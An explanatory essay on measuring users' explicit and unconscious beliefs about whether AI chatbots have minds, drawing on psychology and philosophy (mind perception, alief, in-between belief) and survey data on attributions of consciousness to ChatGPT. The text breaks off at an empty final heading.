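# Measuring what users unconsciously believe about an AI system's mind

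## What is being measured when researchers study beliefs about an AI's mind?

Many chatbot users say these programs have no mind but sometimes treat them as if they did. Psychologists and philosophers want to know whether this behavior reflects a belief that users keep to themselves or hold without noticing, and whether anyone can measure it. The methods come largely from older research on attitudes and prejudice, where psychologists have argued for more than two decades about what "implicit" measures capture.

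A user might give ChatGPT the lowest possible score for pleasure, fear and guilt on a questionnaire, then insult it that evening over a botched spreadsheet and type "sorry, that was unfair" a minute later. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, describes a similar case in which a user may sincerely deny that chatbots are conscious yet feel guilt after insulting one, which would suggest an attitude at odds with the denial. Courtesy of this kind is common, and Moore (2026), in *70% of Brits say please or thank you when speaking to AI*, adds that some Britons also apologise.

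Courtesy alone is poor evidence that users believe a chatbot feels anything now, however, because they can have other reasons to be polite. According to Scripps News' *Most office workers say please and thank you to AI*, Talker Research polled 2,000 US office workers who use AI, and 64% thought it important to show the systems common courtesy. Some said that polite prompts get better answers. One wanted to avoid a habit of rudeness that might carry over to people, and another joked about staying in favor with future robot overlords.

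The user with the spreadsheet may have apologised from habit, as people do when they bump into a chair. She may believe that the chatbot has feelings but have been too embarrassed to say so on the questionnaire. Or she may be unaware that she holds this belief, even though it affects her behaviour. Only this last case should be called "unconscious belief". To show it, a researcher would need to find behaviour that habit and self-interest do not explain, and evidence that she is unable, rather than just unwilling, to report the reason for it.

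Many users say openly what they believe about an AI's mind, so researchers can find these beliefs by reading the transcripts. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines conversations in which users' beliefs had become delusional. Every participant had misjudged the chatbot's sentience, and one wrote of "a conversation between two sentient beings".

### Mind attribution, agency and experience

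Mind attribution, which researchers also call mind perception, means treating a system as having mental states such as thoughts, intentions or feelings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) defines anthropomorphism as the attribution of human-like properties to non-human entities. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. Someone who thinks that a frog feels hunger attributes a mental state without treating the frog as human-like, and someone who calls a satnav "she" because of its voice may have no view about its mind.

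"Treating as" is meant to be weaker than "believing". Theriault and Young (2014) observe that people can think of a clock or a car as having a mind of its own while understanding that a real mind might require a brain. People can use the same words whether they are pretending, half believe what they say, or are fully convinced of it.

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) gives the standard account of which mental capacities people attribute to others. Online respondents saw thirteen characters, including a baby, a frog, a dead woman, God, and a robot called Kismet that responds to people with its gaze, facial expressions and babble. Each respondent chose one of eighteen mental capacities, such as feeling pain or making plans, or one of six personal judgements, such as which character they liked more, and compared the characters on it two at a time, for a total of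 78 comparisons.

The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to calculate each character's average score on each capacity, then looked at which capacities rise and fall together across characters. If the characters that score high on hunger also score high on fear, a single judgement may underlie both. They used factor analysis, a statistical method, to look for a few such judgements that together account for most of the variation in the averages.

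Two dimensions, experience and agency, explained 96% of the variation in respondents' answers. Experience, the capacity to feel, accounted for 88% and included hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency, the capacity to think, plan and act, accounted for 8% and included self-control, morality, memory, planning, thought, communication and the recognition of emotion. Respondents rated God high in agency and low in experience.

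The dimensions also correlated differently with moral judgments. How much respondents thought a character deserved punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with its agency and 0.22 with its experience. How painful they would find it to harm the character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience.

The user's apology for an insult makes most sense if the chatbot can feel, whereas handing over her spreadsheet assumes only that it has some competence. She can consistently rate the chatbot as clever but unable to feel, and only the apology fits poorly with those ratings.

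The public broadly sees ChatGPT as intelligent but unfeeling. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports how 410 US adults rated it on twenty mental states from 1 to 100. Capacities grouped as "intelligence", such as reasoning, planning and memory, averaged 59, while those grouped as experience averaged 12. A study of hidden beliefs needs to measure differences between people, so this analysis is in one important respect closer to the present problem than that of Gray and colleagues (2007). Colombatto and colleagues analysed how people differed in their ratings of one system, whereas Gray and colleagues analysed how characters differed as rated by an average respondent.

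Consciousness relates about equally to both dimensions. In the *Supporting Online Material for Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray and colleagues list how closely each capacity follows each dimension, with 1 as a perfect match. Consciousness, which they described to respondents as having experiences and being aware of things, scored 0.71 on experience and 0.69 on agency. If a survey asks only whether a chatbot is conscious, some people may therefore answer about feeling and others about thinking.

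None of these measures can show whether ChatGPT has any of these capacities, so a hidden attribution may be correct. Colombatto and colleagues note that people's tendency to attribute mental states to AI is independent of whether the systems have them. Freire and colleagues also treat what the evidence warrants as a separate question, to be answered for each capacity individually. The questionnaire and the apology are evidence about the user, and would remain so even if someone proved that chatbots feel pain or that they cannot.

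### Three meanings of "implicit"

A self-report measure asks people directly what they think or feel. *Self-reports are better measurement instruments than implicit measures* (Corneille and Gawronski, 2024) defines an implicit measure as one based on performance (response times, error rates, response frequencies) under conditions that favour automatic processing. The best known is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), a sorting task that compares how fast people respond when different pairs of categories share a response key. The apology is a behavioural indicator, meaning conduct or wording in an interaction with an AI from which an observer infers that the person attributes a mind to it, without a direct question or a timed test.

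The difficulty lies in the adjective. "Implicit" can mean:

- indirect: the procedure does not ask people for the thing that the researcher wants to know;
- automatic: the response arises without intention, with little effort, beyond control or outside awareness, features that need not occur together;
- unconscious: the person has a mental state and cannot report it.

In *Implicit?*, Corneille and Hütter (2020) review how attitude researchers use the term "implicit" and argue for dropping it. One of the meanings they found refers to attitudes that people store as mental associations. They also show how easily writers move from describing how an attitude was measured to making a claim about the mind. One of their examples is *Implicit Social Cognition*, in which Greenwald and Lai (2020) define "implicit" as only "indirectly measured" but begin their abstract with attitudes "of which the actor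 may lack awareness". Greenwald and Lai close by warning against equating implicit with unconscious, an interpretation that they say research has not established.

An indirect question need not measure anything unconscious. It can be about something people know perfectly well, such as whether they have used AI. For *Underreporting of AI use* (2026), Ling, Kale and Imas asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers' use. About 60% said they used it themselves, but they put their peers' use at 90%, according to the University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?*. The two figures should match on average, since every respondent is also somebody's peer. The researchers attribute the gap to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. In a second survey, undergraduates who commented on the results mostly mentioned shame and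 wanting to seem competent. KQED, an American public broadcaster, cautions that students may instead be overestimating their peers' use, or that both may be happening.

The list experiment is an even clearer example. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used one to study cheating with AI among Vietnamese undergraduates. Usually, one group of respondents counts how many of, say, four harmless statements are true of them, and another group does the same with those four plus a sensitive one. If the averages are 2.0 and 2.3, about 30% of the second group presumably counted the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted to it. The procedure is indirect, but respondents can take their time over the count, and they know what they did. If a researcher put "I think chatbots have feelings" on such a list and the estimate was higher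 than the questionnaire's figure, the natural inference would be that some users conceal what they think.

In *Implicit Measures in Social Cognition Research*, Fazio and Olson (2003) argued that when an implicit measure and a questionnaire disagree, the person may be unaware of what the implicit measure detected or may be reluctant to admit it, and the disagreement alone does not show which. They therefore wanted psychologists to call the measure "implicit", not the attitude, unless there was separate evidence that the person was unaware of the attitude.

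Automatic responses need not be unconscious either. Someone who says sorry to a chair does so without meaning to, but notices at once. Answers to a direct question can also reveal an influence that the person is unaware of. For example, people tend to like things more after repeated exposure. Psychologists often treat this effect as a model case of implicit cognition, but Corneille and Hütter point out that researchers typically demonstrate it with self-reports.

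### Reliability and validity

Suppose a researcher has chosen a procedure and used it to score each user. How useful the scores are depends on several properties that people easily confuse, and the example of a bathroom scale helps distinguish them.

A reliable measure gives consistent results. Internal consistency is agreement among the items or trials of a psychological measure in one sitting, like a bathroom scale giving the same reading five times in a minute. Test-retest reliability is agreement between sittings, like the scale giving much the same reading the next morning, when the person's weight has hardly changed. Greenwald and Lai note that implicit measures generally have lower test-retest reliability than internal consistency, because part of what makes responses agree on one day is gone by the next. For example, a quarrel with a chatbot that morning might shift all of a user's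 responses that day but not the next.

A consistent measure can still mislead. If a man always weighs himself in his work boots, his readings may be consistent, but each is two kilograms too high. A timed test can mislead in a similar way if people who are slow and careful at every task score differently from quick people, regardless of what they think about chatbots.

Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures what researchers say it captures. A scale measures weight well but would be a dubious measure of body fat, since a rower and an office worker of the same height and weight can have different amounts of fat. Similarly, counting users' apologies to a chatbot could be a poor measure of whether they attribute a mind to it, because the count may mostly reflect manners.

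Predictive validity is how well a measure predicts an outcome, such as whether people who weigh more are more likely to develop diabetes. Incremental validity is how much a measure improves the prediction when another measure is already in use. A doctor who knows a patient's waist measurement may learn little more about the risk of diabetes from the patient's weight, even if weight alone would have predicted the disease quite well. In research on AI, the measure already in use is usually a questionnaire, which is inexpensive. If the questionnaire already identifies the users who will follow a chatbot's bad advice, a timed test is worth adding only if it identifies some that the questionnaire missed.

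Poor reliability undermines both construct validity and prediction. A scale whose readings jump by ten kilograms from one minute to the next cannot track body fat or forecast anything. Good prediction does not establish construct validity, however. How often people apologise to a chatbot might predict who becomes attached to it only because people who use it for hours a day have more occasions to apologise.

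### Overtrust, deference and emotional reliance

The subject is of practical interest because of three outcomes. Overtrust is relying on a system more than its performance warrants. Deference is replacing one's own judgement with the system's. Emotional reliance is depending on a system for comfort, company or emotional stability.

Overtrust and deference often occur together, but they call for different evidence. In an experiment by Colombatto and colleagues, participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw an answer that the researchers presented as ChatGPT's, and could then change their own. The answers actually came from earlier participants, which let the researchers control the advice. When the advice contradicted them, participants switched 58% of the time, and this switching is enough on its own to show deference.

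Researchers also have to know how good the advice was to call this overtrust. The advice was right 62.5% of the time and participants' own first answers 62.7% of the time, so someone who knew both figures would have had no reason to switch more often than not. The switching left accuracy almost unchanged, at 63.1%. Because overtrust depends on performance, researchers can establish it without deciding whether the system has a mind.

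Peters argues that if attributions of consciousness express genuine beliefs, they may reveal that users overestimate what chatbots can do and so risk trusting them too much. The usual remedy, a notice that the chatbot is not sentient, looks weak if users believe it is conscious but deny believing this. Replika's makers market the companion chatbot as an "empathetic friend" and state on a subpage that it is not a sentient being. A user who already says on every questionnaire that it is not sentient would learn nothing from the notice, and a company that screened its customers by questionnaire would not identify her as at risk.

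All this holds only if attributing a mind to a chatbot contributes to dependence on it. Loneliness could instead lead a person both to talk to a chatbot as a friend and to depend on it. In that case, correcting her beliefs about its mind, whether conscious or unconscious, would not reduce her dependence.

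## If a user denies that a chatbot has a mind but treats it as having one, what does the user believe?

Even if the user who apologised to ChatGPT over a spreadsheet answered the questionnaire sincerely and had nothing to gain by apologising, philosophers and psychologists would disagree about what she believes. Some would say she was playing along, others that she reacted without any view of the chatbot's mind, and others that she half believes, or unknowingly believes, that it has feelings. These answers imply different things about what she will do next, so experiments can help decide between them.

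Users' words and actions sometimes only seem to conflict. A user who says that a chatbot is not conscious and then asks what it "knows" about tax law has not contradicted herself. Attributing knowledge to a chatbot assumes less about it than attributing conscious experience does, as *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) argues. Guilt over insulting a chatbot is a better test of whether a user's behavior conflicts with her denial.

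### Ten attitudes behind one sentence

Peters starts from people who say that a chatbot is conscious and asks what attitude that statement might express. His taxonomy has three dimensions:

- commitment, which is practical if it concerns only how ready someone is to say the thing, and epistemic if she treats it as true in her own reasoning and decisions, perhaps even against counterevidence;
- belief status, which is whether the attitude is a belief at all, as opposed to, say, a supposition;
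- pathology, which is whether the attitude departs from normal standards of rationality and psychological functioning, as a delusion does.

Three of the ten attitudes involve saying that a chatbot is conscious without treating this as true. A company that tries to attract customers by implying its product has feelings, and is ready to retract the claim, engages in strategic pretence. A survey respondent who gives whatever answer seems expected shows conformist affirmation. A member of an online fan forum who says a chatbot is conscious out of loyalty to the group shows allegiance affirmation.

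In two further attitudes, the user treats the statement as true without believing it. In imaginative affirmation, she treats it as true within a game or story she enjoys. In acceptance, she uses it as a premise for practical reasons, as scientists use Newtonian mechanics where it is accurate enough. Someone unsure whether chatbots can suffer might accept that they can, as a precaution.

The other five are at least partly beliefs. In-between belief falls somewhere between believing and not believing. A newcomer might have an unbiased belief if she infers consciousness from fluent conversation but would change her mind if she learned more. Someone with a biased belief explains the counterevidence away, perhaps because she wants company. A non-bizarre delusion is more rigid and does harm, as when a man remains certain that his chatbot loves him even as the conviction ends his marriage. In a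 bizarre delusion, the supposed consciousness becomes part of a fantastical story, such as one in which the chatbot is a god.

The order runs roughly from weak to strong commitment, but Peters warns against reading it as a single scale. For example, a biased belief is less rational than an unbiased one but involves more commitment, because it survives counterevidence.

The user with the spreadsheet says the opposite of what the people in this taxonomy say, but some of the categories still fit her. Imagination and acceptance do not require belief, so she could sincerely deny that ChatGPT has feelings and still apologise to it as part of a game, or just in case it does.

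Peters adds that any of these attitudes may be explicit or implicit (largely unconscious). He also remarks that empirical studies of consciousness attribution to AI had relied exclusively on self-report, and so had investigated only explicit attitudes. This remark covers only consciousness, not other mental capacities that people might attribute to a machine. Because the taxonomy also concentrates on explicit attitudes, it does little to explain how a user can sincerely deny that a chatbot has a mind and still apologize to it out of guilt, which several older theories address.

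### Responses without belief

In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to computers, including gender stereotypes, politeness and reciprocity. They concluded that people do this mindlessly, carrying over habits from their dealings with one another. One of their examples does not seem to involve a mind: people thought that a "specialist" television set provided better content than a "generalist" one. Nass and Moon also rejected anthropomorphism as an explanation of their findings. If they are right, the user apologised out of habit, as people do after insulting someone, and she need not have any conscious or unconscious belief about ChatGPT's feelings.

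It is less clear what should happen once she stops to think. If she apologised because she was not paying attention to what ChatGPT is, she should stop apologising when she does pay attention. But in *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) described people's tendency to equate media with real life and wrote that "thinking will not make it go away". Inattention alone cannot explain a response that persists after reflection.

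In *The Embodied Hijack*, Macrine (2026) proposes that people's brains treat sustained, responsive conversation as a sign of an agent, even when they know better, because throughout human evolution it came only from living bodies. Macrine predicts that people's responses to a system will depend on how fully it reproduces such signals, regardless of what they believe about it. If Macrine is right, making ChatGPT reply in terse fragments should reduce the user's guilt more than explaining how language models work would.

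In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2007) introduced the term "alief" for reactions that persist in this way. She describes visitors to a glass walkway that extends 70 feet from the rim of the Grand Canyon. They must believe it will hold, or they would not step onto it, yet one woman clung to a security guard's arm. She says such visitors "alieve" that they are in danger. An alief is a cluster of associated contents, typically a representation, a feeling and a readiness to act, which something in a person's surroundings or thoughts activates all at once. The user's alief might be "hurt someone, guilt, say sorry".

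Gendler argues that when people act against what they say they believe, they are not just in doubt. If a filmgoer who shrieks at a monster had thought it might leave the screen, she would be relieved afterward that it hadn't, and she isn't. People haven't forgotten what they believe either, since someone can hesitate on a glass walkway while thinking about how safe it is.

An experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and colleagues also helps Gendler distinguish alief from imagination. Participants watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled the bottles. One label read "sucrose, table sugar". The other read "not sodium cyanide, not poison" and had a skull and crossbones with the word "not" before it. Participants were reluctant to drink sugar water made from the second bottle, though they knew it held sugar and the label's wording should have led them to think of it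 as harmless. Seeing the word "cyanide" seems to have been enough to put them off. A notice that reads "this chatbot cannot be hurt" might similarly remind a user of hurting someone, whereas "this program predicts text" would not. If the user merely had a false belief, both notices should help to correct it.

In *Resisting Aliefs*, Kwong (2012) objects that ordinary beliefs and desires fully explain many of Gendler's cases. The user may feel guilty because she doesn't want to be a cruel person and believes she has just typed something cruel. This explanation requires no special mental state and no belief that ChatGPT was hurt.

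Others think that users who deny a chatbot has a mind but treat it as having one are pretending. Clark and Fischer (2023), in *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, compare a robot to Michelangelo's *David*. A visitor can think about the marble itself, the marble as a statue, or the biblical warrior it depicts. People can likewise attend to a robot's machinery, see the machine as a depiction of a character, or play along as if talking to the character. Clark and Fischer also count virtual assistants such as Siri and Alexa as depictions, so their proposal extends to chatbots.

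Clark and Fischer's main evidence that social responses to robots aren't automatic is how easily people stop making them. In one recorded encounter, a robot brought water to three Danish adults and said "Cheers!" in English. A woman they call Beth raised her glass and answered, then immediately turned to her companions and spoke Danish, which would have been very rude in front of a person. The two men with her never treated the robot as a companion. This is hard to reconcile with the view that everybody responds socially and automatically. But we can't tell from one conversation whether Beth was pretending, because she might have answered from habit and then noticed that the robot had no arms.

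Malle and Zhao (2023) point out that Clark and Fischer sometimes claim that robots are depictions and sometimes that people think of them as depictions. Only the second claim is about psychology, and it could be false of a particular user even if the first were true. In *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, Rueben (2023) suspects that people may be unable to report accurately that they are interpreting a robot as a depiction. If so, a user who says "I wasn't pretending" might be wrong, and researchers could mistake unnoticed pretence for an unconscious belief.

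Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, draws a related distinction between ironic attributions, which people don't mean literally, and unironic ones, which they do. People attribute motives to characters in novels ironically, but they mean it when they say their dog is afraid of thunder. Shevlin mentions two signs that an attribution is unironic: the person would sincerely endorse it on reflection, and may take risks for it, as the Google engineer Blake Lemoine did in 2022 when he sought legal representation for the company's language model LaMDA.

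These two signs can conflict. If a user denies that her chatbot has a mind whenever someone asks but makes sacrifices for it, her answers suggest that she is treating it as having one ironically, while her sacrifices suggest that she is sincere. Shevlin acknowledges that the distinction between irony and sincerity is not always clear-cut and that some users may not know how seriously to take their own words. He also thinks that ironic distance is hard to maintain with companion chatbots, because their designers use emotive language and relationship-building to erode it. A user who began by playing along might therefore become sincere without deciding to.

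### Partial and hidden beliefs

Perhaps the question of whether the user believes the chatbot has a mind has no yes-or-no answer. Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) argues that people are often in states that neither "believes" nor "does not believe" describes accurately. His *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* gives the example of Juliet, a white philosophy professor who sincerely argues that all races are equally intelligent but is surprised whenever a black student says something clever. On his view, to believe something is to have a cluster of dispositions to say, feel, infer and do certain things. Juliet has some of the dispositions that go with believing the races are equally intelligent but lacks others, so a plain yes or no would not describe her accurately.

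Schwitzgebel would presumably say the same of a user who denies that ChatGPT has feelings but feels guilty about insulting it, and who doesn't mind deleting their conversations. A full description of her attitude would list what she does in each situation.

Rowbottom (2007), in *«In-between believing» and degrees of belief*, replies that degrees of belief could account for such states. The user might be 2% confident that ChatGPT has feelings while she fills in the questionnaire and 30% confident just after she insults the chatbot. Schwitzgebel objects that this doesn't explain her overall attitude. People keep their beliefs when they turn to other things, so an account of what she believes should also cover her view of chatbots while she is mowing the lawn. He adds that Juliet can have a racist reaction at the same moment she sincerely judges the races equal, and that a single level of confidence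 cannot capture both.

Other philosophers think a person can hold a belief that they reject. Schwitzgebel reports that David Hunter allows for "alienated" beliefs, which people hold while judging them false, and that Brie Gertler seems to allow someone to believe both a claim and its negation. Neither position requires the belief to be unconscious. Juliet could be fully aware of her bias, just as the user could say, "I know it's silly, but part of me thinks I hurt it." An unconscious belief would still affect a person's reasoning, but the person could not report having it.

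### What each account predicts

Four situations help to distinguish these accounts. A researcher could ask the user to reflect on what ChatGPT is before she types again, or give her evidence she accepts that it cannot feel. The researcher could also offer her £50 to spend five minutes insulting a chatbot, so that she would have to give up the money to be kind. A bet on whether chatbots have feelings wouldn't work, because nobody could settle it. Finally, the user could learn a new fact that has practical consequences only if the chatbot has feelings.

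Gendler supplies most of the predictions for alief. Those for the other accounts mostly follow from how each describes the user's state.

| Account | She reflects | She accepts evidence that it cannot feel | Kindness costs her £50 | She learns a relevant new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mindless social response | Guilt fades if inattention caused it; Reeves and Nass would expect it to persist | Little change while the chatbot still seems social | She takes the money | She draws no conclusions from its supposed feelings |
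| Alief | Guilt persists beside a firm denial | Little change until she forms new associations | She takes the money but hesitates | She reasons from her denial, though particular words may still upset her |
| In-between belief | Judgement and feeling may stay divided | Some responses change and others lag | It depends on which dispositions she has | She draws some conclusions and misses others |
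| Pretence, depiction or ironic attribution | She can usually recognise the game and stop | No change, since she never believed it | She drops the game and takes the money | She draws conclusions within the game only |
| Unironic attribution | She endorses it and withdraws her denial | She revises it, unless bias protects it | She may refuse, for the chatbot's sake | She plans around its feelings and can say why |
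| Unconscious belief | She still denies it and explains her guilt in some other way | Guilt weakens if the evidence reaches the belief | She may refuse and give another reason | She plans around its feelings without recognising why |

Reflection is the least informative of the four situations. If a user sincerely denies that the chatbot has a mind but still feels guilty, the guilt could be due to an alief, an in-between belief or an unconscious belief.

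Offering money is a better way to detect pretence. Gendler discusses the philosopher H. H. Price's example of a man who steps into a muddy street to avoid walking under a ladder, but walks under it without unease if he is about to miss his train. Price called this a half-belief, which people drop when circumstances change. Gendler doubts that the visitors on the glass walkway could do the same. She writes that she would cross a glass bridge to rescue her child from the far side of a chasm, but would still shudder. A user who takes the £50 and types insults happily was probably playing along or following a habit, whereas one who takes it and winces may have an alief.

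She might refuse the money even if she does not believe the chatbot has feelings. She may dislike being cruel, as Kwong's objection suggests, or find it degrading to be cruel for money. The researcher would therefore need a comparison, such as offering to pay her to type the same insults into a blank document. If she refuses that too, her refusal to insult the chatbot has little to do with what she believes about its mind.

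Giving the user a new fact is the hardest test to design but the most informative. Suppose a company offers her a free and better chatbot, after which the old version will stop running. She keeps postponing the upgrade and says she is busy. She may believe that stopping the old version would harm it, or she may just like its style. The researcher then tells her that the company will keep the old version running for other customers, though she will never use it again. If she wants to keep it for herself, this should not change her willingness to upgrade. If she believes that stopping it would harm it, she should now be more willing. A habit of apologising to people would not explain that change. Pretence might, because people can reason elaborately inside a story, so the researcher should also make her give up something for each day she delays.

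The row for in-between belief fits almost any mixture of results. That would be a serious fault in a theory of what causes the user's behaviour, but Schwitzgebel is mainly proposing a way to describe people whose dispositions are divided, and he defends it partly on pragmatic grounds. He could still count the user as an in-between believer even if a researcher found that she has an alief. The experiment would help show whether the label is useful in her case. If all her responses except a brief pang of guilt matched her denial, it would be simpler to say that she does not believe ChatGPT has feelings.

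### Must a belief enter inference?

A critic might say that the unconscious belief in the last row cannot exist. Beliefs combine to support conclusions and plans. For example, someone who believes that the shop closes at five and sees that it is half past four concludes that she should hurry. If the user's supposed belief produces guilt after an insult but never contributes to a conclusion or a plan, "association" would be a better name for it. Gendler separates alief from belief for a similar reason, since belief responds to evidence while alief persists after a person learns that its content is false. The objection also fits Peters's definition of epistemic commitment, which requires a person to use the claim in her inferences.

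The objection is right about an attitude that never enters inference. Even Schwitzgebel, who thinks feelings and habits should count towards belief, says that a representation somewhere in the mind is not enough. Early vision involves representations that nobody believes, and belief requires broader integration with the rest of a person's thinking.

But the critic goes too far if "inference" means only reasoning that the user can put into words. In *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, Marley-Payne opposes the view that people whose words and actions conflict believe what they say. He says the view is attractive partly because of the idea that beliefs are intelligent states and that only conscious or linguistic processes are intelligent enough to involve them. But much intelligent thought is neither conscious nor linguistic. Schwitzgebel notes that logic teachers spot fallacies in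 homework without working through the rules, and people's habits often adjust when they learn something new.

His example of an absent-minded driver shows how a person can plan around an assumption they would reject. Ben reads that the bridge on his way to work is closed, but the next day he drives towards it. That could be mere habit, but he also allows no extra time for the journey, and he persuades his spouse to collect the dry cleaning because he overlooks that his new route goes past the shop. He plans his day as if the bridge were open, though he would say at once that it was closed if anyone asked.

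Ben has only forgotten, and he corrects himself when he sees the bridge. An unconscious believer would go on planning around the chatbot's feelings after being reminded that she denies it has any, without recognising why. The user's apology does not show that she has an unconscious belief, and neither would a fast response in an IAT that paired chatbots with feelings, since an association could produce either. The postponed upgrade would be better evidence if she kept accepting the drawbacks of the delay, changed her mind about waiting when she heard that the old version would keep running, and sincerely could not say why that news mattered to her.

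## What do questionnaires about AI minds capture?

Any claim that a user unconsciously believes ChatGPT has feelings starts with her saying that it doesn't. If she misread the question, or was thinking of film robots when she answered, then apologizing to ChatGPT may not conflict with anything she believes. So even researchers who mistrust questionnaires need to know what the answers mean.

### The main instruments

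Most researchers ask people to rate a system on a list of mental capacities. Colombatto and colleagues, for example, asked "To what extent do you think ChatGPT is capable of planning?", with answers from 1 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much"). For *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 US adults without AI expertise to rate large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, on 40 capacities from 1 to 7. Most participants had just watched a short video about the technology. Ratings averaged 4.7 for perceptual and cognitive capacities such as remembering, 2.6 for social and emotional ones such as pride, and 1.7 for a group that included hunger and tiredness.

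A quicker option is a single question about consciousness. *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2024) used one with a scale from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, "clearly has conscious ...". The question takes seconds to answer, but researchers cannot check the internal consistency of a single item.

Roboticists often use the Godspeed questionnaires, which Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. Respondents rate a robot on five-point scales between opposites. The anthropomorphism questionnaire has five such scales: fake to natural, machinelike to humanlike, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and moving rigidly to moving elegantly. Only the consciousness scale is plainly about having a mind. A respondent who is certain that a graceful android has no inner life could give it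 1 for consciousness and 5 on every other scale, and the android would still average 4.2.

Other scales measure a person's general tendency to anthropomorphise. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) averaged eight items of this kind, such as "To what extent does a tree have a mind of its own". The score doesn't measure what a person believes about any particular machine, so someone who scores high may still think chatbots have no mind.

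Researchers have no standard questionnaire for measuring mind attribution to robots. Existing questionnaires mostly treat it as one part of a tendency to anthropomorphise, and their designers disagree about how to define it and how many dimensions it has. Scores are therefore hard to compare, and a person can score high without attributing a mind to the robot.

### From ratings to dimensions

Researchers reduce twenty or forty ratings to two or three dimensions by looking at which ratings go together. Suppose people rate a chatbot on happiness, hope, memory and planning. Happiness and hope correlate at 0.8, as do memory and planning, and each feeling correlates with each thinking capacity at 0.2. If the researcher rescales each item to a variance of 1, the total variance to explain is 4.

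Principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, finds the weighted sum of the items that captures the most variance. In this example, that sum weights all four items equally and captures 1 + 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.2 units, or 55% of the total. The next component is the two feelings minus the two thinking capacities, which captures 1 + 0.8 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 1.4 units, or 35%. The last two components capture 5% each, and most researchers would drop them. They would then usually rotate the two they kept, which redistributes the same 90% so that one component follows the feelings and the other follows the thinking capacities. Only then do researchers choose the names "experience" and "intelligence", based on which items follow which component.

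When Colombatto and colleagues applied this method to real ratings of twenty capacities, two components explained 45% and 19% of the variance, leaving more than a third unexplained. Ratings of happiness, enjoyment and passion closely followed the first component, and ratings of memory, deciding and communication followed the second.

The analysis can only find dimensions among the items researchers include. Colombatto and colleagues had chosen ten capacities to represent experience and ten to represent intelligence, so finding two dimensions was more a check on that choice than a discovery. Chen and colleagues sorted their 40 capacities into "body", "heart" and "mind", based mainly on earlier research into how people rate humans, animals, objects and robots. They placed "being conscious" under body, alongside hunger, and "being self-aware" under heart, alongside pride. Few people would guess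 these placements from the words, though some respondents may have taken "conscious" to mean "awake".

### How many people think ChatGPT is conscious?

Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 US adults in mid-2023, and two-thirds gave ChatGPT a consciousness rating above 1. In a University of Waterloo press release, Colombatto concluded that for most of the public AI consciousness "is already a reality". Live Science went further in *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'*, likening these experiences to those of humans. But the median rating was only 16, as Caviola (2025) notes in *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI*. He argues that people who attribute so little sentience to ChatGPT do not attribute enough for it to matter morally.

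Later surveys show the same gap between the share of people who choose anything above the lowest possible answer and the typical answer. *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* used a 1–100 scale in Poland. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked Americans for the probability that AI systems already have subjective experience. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (2025) used a five-point scale of how likely it is that AI could be conscious.

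| Survey | Respondents | What they rated | Above the floor | Typical answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 US adults, 2023 | ChatGPT's consciousness, 1–100 | 67% | Median 16 |
| Colombatto and colleagues | 410 US adults, 2024 | ChatGPT's consciousness, 1–100 | 57% | Median 6, mean 21.5 |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 people in Poland | ChatGPT's consciousness, 1–100 | 74% | Not in the abstract |
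| *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* | 123 people | Likelihood that AI could be conscious, 1–5 | 91% | Not comparable |
| Dreksler and colleagues | 825 US adults, 2024 | Probability that AI has subjective experience now | Not reported | Median 5%, mean 16% |

Counting everyone above the scale's minimum of 1 puts a rating of 2 in the same group as a rating of 100. In the 2024 survey of 410 adults, 57% chose a rating above 1, but the median was 6, so raising the threshold by five points on the hundred-point scale would remove the majority. The mean was 21.5, which implies that at most 41% of respondents chose 51 or higher, since a larger share would have raised the mean even if everyone else had chosen 1. Most respondents were therefore on the "does not have conscious experiences" side of the scale.

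The above-the-floor rule also gives a strange result for experts. Dreksler and colleagues put their question to AI researchers as well, and the median answer was 1%. About half or more of the researchers gave a probability above zero, so under this rule they would count as attributing consciousness to AI. It seems more natural to say they were leaving room for error.

A score of 16 on the consciousness item is also ambiguous. The word "clearly" at both ends of the scale suggests that it measures confidence, so 16 would mean "probably not". But the University of Waterloo's release described people as attributing "some degree" of consciousness, as if 16 meant a small amount of it. Someone who is sure that ChatGPT is slightly conscious and someone who thinks there is a one-in-six chance that it is fully conscious could both choose 16. Asking for a probability, as Dreksler and colleagues did,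 removes this ambiguity.

Comparisons are more reliable between surveys that use the same question. The share of Americans who chose the lowest rating rose from 33% in 2023 to 43% in 2024. The later survey also included the task with advice about countries' populations, but this is unlikely to explain the rise. Participants who did that task before rating consciousness gave slightly higher ratings than those who did it afterwards, though the evidence for a difference was weak. Americans may have become more sceptical, or the two samples may have differed in some other way. Either way, these two surveys do not support the idea that the public was steadily coming to see ChatGPT as conscious.

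### What moves the answers

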